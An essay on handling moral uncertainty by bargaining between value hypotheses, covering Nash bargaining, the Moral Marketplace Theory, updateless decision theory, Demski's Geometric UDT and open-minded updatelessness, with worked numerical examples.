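Suppose an agent controls all the resources in its universe, which is equally likely to contain 10 or 1,000 units. The agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses about value. On the first, value is proportional to the resources spent on creating happy lives. On the second, all that matters is looking after the people who already exist, which takes 10 units. We can imagine an expansive delegate speaking for the first hypothesis and a modest delegate speaking for the second.

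| | Small universe (expansive, modest) | Large universe (expansive, modest) | Expected value, expansive | Expected value, modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5, 5 | 500, 500 | 252.5 | 7.5 |
| Modest delegate takes ten units first | 0, 10 | 990, 10 | 495 | 10 |

Both delegates do better with the bargain, and they still would if we multiplied all of one delegate's values by a million. They need a common scale only to choose among bargains. For example, they could agree that the modest delegate gets eight units in a small universe instead of ten, which gives expected values of 496 and 9. One delegate gains 1 and the other loses 1, and without a common scale we can't say which change matters more.

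If the universe turns out to be small, the modest delegate gets everything under the original bargain. The agent then uses no resources to create happy lives, even though it still thinks there is a 50% chance that they are what matters.

*Beyond Astronomical Waste*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses an argument of this kind about our own universe. A total utilitarian might reason that they should have traded away influence in a universe like ours for influence in much larger ones, and should now behave as if they had. The same reasoning applies to the total utilitarian part of a person's moral uncertainty. The essay grants that a total utilitarian may reject this argument.

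Our figures overstate the benefit of the bargain. The expansive delegate gains only because the modest one would otherwise have left 490 units unused in a large universe. If the modest delegate would give them up anyway, the expected values without a bargain are 497.5 for the expansive delegate and 7.5 for the modest one, and the expansive delegate loses 2.5 by agreeing.

The argument works better if the modest delegate always benefits from having more. Suppose x units are worth √x on the second hypothesis. An equal split then wastes nothing, and is worth 252.5 to the expansive delegate and 12.3 to the modest one. If the modest delegate instead takes all ten units in a small universe and gives the expansive delegate 25 of its 500 units in a large one, these figures rise to 262.5 and 12.5. The expansive delegate again gets nothing if the universe is small.

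### Parliaments and markets

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. This leaves open how the delegates would bargain. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and use a rule that the mathematician John Nash devised for people who can all gain from an agreement.

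For two hypotheses with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the rule selects the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂.

Here u₁(a) is the value of a on the first hypothesis, and d₁ is the value, on the same hypothesis, of the delegates failing to agree. The rule considers only options that leave neither delegate worse off than if they failed to agree. Multiplying all the values on the first hypothesis by k multiplies the product by k^p₁ for every option, so the best option stays the same. Adding a constant to all those values doesn't change the best option either, because the constant cancels inside the brackets.

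In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) gives each theory's representative a starting share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this into the Moral Marketplace Theory. In one of their cases, Jane is giving away her savings. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people.

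| Where the money goes | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| All to a fertility charity | 10 | −10 |
| All to a contraception charity | −10 | 10 |
| Half to each of these | 0 | 0 |
| All to malaria nets | 3 | 3 |

If the two representatives can't agree, each spends half the money on its favourite charity, and the two donations cancel out. Buying nets gives both a gain of 3, and no other use of the money has a higher product of gains, so Jane should buy nets. She should still buy nets if we multiply the anti-natalist values by ten. If she averaged the values instead, she would now fund contraception, which is worth 45 on average, compared with 16.5 for nets.

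The rule therefore gives a theory no extra influence for implying that the stakes are enormous. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that an improbable theory can still determine the choice if failure to reach agreement would be disastrous by the standards of a more probable one.

### What happens if the delegates disagree

Someone has to decide what would happen if talks between imaginary negotiators broke down, whereas with real negotiators there is usually a fact about this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst result each theory could get, a random choice of theory, or doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues let each representative spend its own share.

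The choice can change the agent's decision. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah must decide which of four grant applications to fund:

| | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

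Suppose Abdullah thinks the two views equally likely. If only the first three applications had arrived, the worst values would be 10 on the first view and 0 on the second. Eradicating the disease would improve on these by 5 and 9, and no other application would have a higher product than its 45. When the application for the rat experiments arrives, the worst value on the first view drops to −50. Cash now gives gains of 60 and 10, with a product of 600, while eradicating the disease gives 65 × 9 = 585, so Abdullah switches to cash because of an application he would never fund.

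Range and variance normalisation had the same weakness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that is worse than another on one theory and no better on the other, which rules out the rats. They note that someone who averages could set the scale in the same way.

### Why a bargain is not a gamble

The Nash rule can't turn doubt about values into ordinary outcome uncertainty, even though it needs no exchange rate. For example, say two hypotheses are equally likely. Option A gives the first delegate a gain of 1 and the second nothing, and option B does the reverse. The product of the gains is zero for each option, so the agent is indifferent between them. But a coin toss between A and B gives each delegate an expected gain of 0.5, which makes the product positive, so the agent prefers the coin toss to either option.

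An agent that maximises expected utility must value a coin toss between two equally good options exactly as much as either option, so it cannot have these preferences. This holds whether it averages its utility functions, enlarges the states or rescales the payoffs. The Nash rule violates the independence axiom.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain where the preference comes from. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising

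p₁ × log(u₁(a) − d₁) + p₂ × log(u₂(a) − d₂).

The agent averages over ordinary risks, such as the coin toss, before taking a logarithm, which makes it cautious about uncertainty over its values. The same order of steps made an agent prefer a donation that depends on a coin to one that depends on θ.

Many people who are torn between a poverty charity and an animal charity want to give something to each. If a donation's value is proportional to its size, the Nash rule allows this, but it ranks a weighted coin toss for the whole sum as equally good. Some count this against the rule, because few people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin.

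Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about a similar case. Someone with 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others could hold a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also offer a version in which the agent does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select.

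### How much should one bargain cover?

The bargain about the universe works only if the delegates negotiate over both possible sizes at once. If they meet after learning that the universe is small, they have ten units to divide. Any change from an equal split would make one of them worse off, so each keeps five.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She thinks utilitarianism and common-sense morality are equally likely to be right. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction. Common-sense morality strongly favours letting the two die and slightly favours helping the homeless.

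If the delegates negotiate over each choice separately, Jenny should toss a coin both times, which has an expected value of 0 on each theory. If they negotiate over both together, each concedes the question that matters less to its theory. Jenny then lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, which is worth 9 out of a possible 10 on each theory. A person who averages the theories' values on a common scale would make the same decisions whether the choices were considered separately or together, provided that on each theory the value of one choice doesn't depend on the other.

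A bargain that covers more choices allows more trades. The widest bargain covers everything the agent might ever do and learn, which makes it a policy in the updateless sense, but nobody could work out such a policy. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the delegates should negotiate only over plans the agent can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both her choices together, so she gets the better result. Under this rule, someone who first thinks about the size of the universe after learning that it is small is not bound by any bargain, because the larger universe is no longer part of any plan they could make.

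In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than averaging. In the version published in 2024, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question whether bargaining is better than averaging that scales each theory's values based on their spread.

### Values that reach into other cases

We have assumed so far that the agent never learns which hypothesis is true. If it does learn this, whether it has any bargain to keep depends on what each hypothesis implies about cases in which that hypothesis is false.

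If happy lives matter only when the first hypothesis is true, and existing people matter only when the second is, the agent can put all its resources into whichever turns out to matter. It then has no bargain to keep, unless someone like Omega makes what happens in one case depend on what the agent would do in the other.

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) examines hypotheses about human values that also assign value to what happens in the world where they are false. Demski calls them "nosy neighbors". In the paper's example, a machine will soon discover whether people value puppies or rainbows, and the two are equally likely. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

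| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

In the first column, an updateless machine learns what people value and acts on it. In the second, it makes rainbows even after discovering that people value puppies. The result also depends on how we scale the two values. If we multiply the value of puppies by 1.2, always making puppies is worth 108, and the machine makes puppies even for people who value rainbows.

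Someone could value things in a world that doesn't exist, though this may seem odd. Demski's example is the Game of Life, a mathematical grid whose patterns develop by fixed rules. Someone could care what happens to those patterns whether or not anyone ever runs the game on a computer. A person could likewise care what would have happened in other circumstances, particularly if someone might simulate those circumstances in detail.

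Demski's solution is a Nash bargain in which the machine does what an updating agent would do if the delegates can't agree. This rules out making only rainbows, because the puppy delegate would get nothing. In this example, neither delegate can gain without the other losing, so the machine can learn what people value and provide it.

The Nash bargain limits how far an agent will act for values it has rejected, but doesn't stop it from acting for them. We can apply the bargain to the universe of unknown size, using √x for the modest delegate and assuming that each delegate cares equally about every case. An updating agent would give everything to the correct hypothesis, for an expected value of 252.5 to the expansive delegate and 8.7 to the modest one. The Nash bargain instead gives the modest delegate all ten units in a small universe and about 340 in a large one, whichever hypothesis is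 correct. This raises the expected values to about 330 for the expansive delegate and 10.8 for the modest one. Under this bargain, an agent that learns that the universe is small and that only happy lives matter must devote nothing to happy lives.

A commenter on Demski's puppy example objected that if both hypotheses count both worlds equally, the machine might as well make rainbows everywhere, since they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that the bargain is better by people's true values, whatever those are. This is correct if we compare the bargain with what an updating agent would do. But if people truly value rainbows in both worlds, making only rainbows is worth 200 to them and the bargain only 100. Demski's proposal therefore protects people from a machine that ignores their real values, but it gives up some expected value to do so.

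Another commenter suggested giving the machine values that apply only to its own world. Demski considers this kind of fix too simple, because human values may also apply to other worlds.

Bargaining also fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product of gains is zero for every permitted policy, and the rule gives no basis for choosing even a change that would benefit every other hypothesis. Demski suggests that the policy might have to satisfy only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the right one.

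### The case for keeping the bargain

A defender of these bargains can point out that an agent that won't keep them does worse by the standards of every hypothesis it started with. The expansive delegate agrees to get nothing in a small universe in return for more in a large one. If the agent always went back to an equal split when it found that the universe was small, the modest delegate would have no reason to give up anything in a large one. The two delegates would then be back at 252.5 and 12.3.

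Before the agent knows the size of the universe, this is a good reason for it to adopt a policy of keeping bargains, but it is less clearly a reason to honour a bargain that nobody made. When two people sign a contract, each can rely on the other and has a complaint if the other backs out, whereas a single agent's deliberation involves no second party. A defender of honouring the bargain has to appeal to the updateless view that the right act is whatever the best policy requires, even if the agent had not thought of that policy in advance.

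Someone who accepts this view for a coin toss might still hesitate here, because acting on the bargain makes the agent produce something it now knows to be worthless. The person who gives Omega $100 at least loses and gains the same kind of thing. But if the correct values extend to other cases, the sacrifice serves those values. On the expansive hypothesis, the agent gives up ten units in this universe in exchange for more happy lives elsewhere. If the values don't extend that far, the agent had no reason to agree to this bargain once it expected to learn which hypothesis was true.

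### Trusting the prior

Even an agent that likes the bargain in principle may doubt the probabilities that made it attractive. In the version where the expansive delegate gives up five units in a small universe to get 25 from the modest delegate in a large one, it gains only if the chance of a large universe is above one sixth. An agent that initially guessed 50% out of carelessness, when its evidence supported 10%, would be keeping a bargain that the expansive delegate should never have accepted.

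*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024) raises this worry by repeating the counterfactual mugging. Omega comes back every week, always referring to the same coin toss. Judged by the agent's prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first. After ten weeks, the agent has paid $1,000 over a single toss that it knows it lost. If the coin is fair, a defender can insist that the tenth payment makes as much sense as the first. But the 50% assigned to a value hypothesis may be little more than a guess, and an agent that never revises it will repeat any resulting mistake every week.

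In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin suggest a compromise for agents that were unaware of some possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of it, the agent revises its prior and works out which plan would have been best under the revised prior. It doesn't revise its prior merely because it has seen how things turned out.

For example, suppose the agent had overlooked a physical theory that would have led it to give a large universe only a 10% chance. Under the revised prior, the bargain was bad for the expansive delegate, so the agent can drop the bargain. If it had overlooked nothing, it would keep the bargain even though the universe turned out to be small. The agent would also need a way to stop itself from wrongly concluding that it had overlooked a possibility whenever a bargain became inconvenient.

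Macé and colleagues are partly concerned with commitment races, in which each agent hurries to commit first so that the others must adapt. They worry that early advanced AI systems might commit to a policy before thinking of many relevant possibilities. An agent could also commit to a policy about values before it has had much time to consider what might be worth caring about.

Defenders of UDT reply that an updateless agent will act on what it learns about its values whenever that policy looks best beforehand, as in the first column of Demski's table. But the prior determines when that policy looks best, so an agent with a badly wrong prior may ignore the evidence that would reveal the error. LessWrong's page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, accepts that UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

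An agent can't avoid choosing between its prior and what it has learned since by deciding case by case which to rely on. If it uses the new information to decide, it has already updated, and if it doesn't, it is relying on its prior again. Open-minded agents compromise by giving up a few bargains they could have kept and keeping a few they may regret.

### Moral truths that were never open

A further objection applies only to some value hypotheses. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, and a person who loves bananas could probably have loved apples, but many philosophers think that basic moral truths couldn't have been different. On this view, if pain is bad, there is no possible world in which it isn't, just as there is none in which 7 × 8 is 54. The agent was then unsure at first only because its reasoning was limited, and no version of it in a different world received the benefit.

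We can test this objection by replacing Omega's coin with a calculation, so that an even trillionth digit of π counts as tails and an odd one as heads. Before anyone calculates the digit, agreeing to pay looks as good as it did with the coin. Once the agent calculates that the digit is even, the case in which it gets paid is impossible. An agent that pays anyway is updateless about logic as well as about what it observes.

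Some puzzles suggest that an agent does badly if it isn't updateless about logic. In a game described by cousin_it, two players each write down a sum of money. Each gets what they wrote if the total is at most $10, and nothing otherwise. A person playing against a far more intelligent opponent can demand $9. As Wei Dai explained in the discussion thirteen years later, the opponent will work out this demand and make the best reply, which is to ask for $1. The opponent loses most of the money because it treats the result of its own calculation as settled. Being updateless about logic would apparently fix this, but Wei Dai added that no one yet knows how to do so without causing other problems.

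Until someone solves that problem, an agent could be updateless about what it observes and still update on what it works out by reasoning. We learn the size of the universe by observation, so an agent still unsure about morality would keep the bargain after discovering that its universe is small. If it later proved to its own satisfaction that only happy lives matter, it would stop giving resources to the modest delegate. But an agent that tasted fruit and learned that it loves bananas would still give one to Omega if the exchange rate was favourable.

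An agent that draws the line there loses some money to opponents who exploit its reasoning, but it can correct a moral mistake by thinking. The line is harder to draw when both kinds of learning contribute to the same conclusion. Someone may give up a moral theory partly because of an argument and partly because she has seen what happens to people who live by it. She would then have to decide how much of her old uncertainty was about the world and how much was about a question with only one possible answer.
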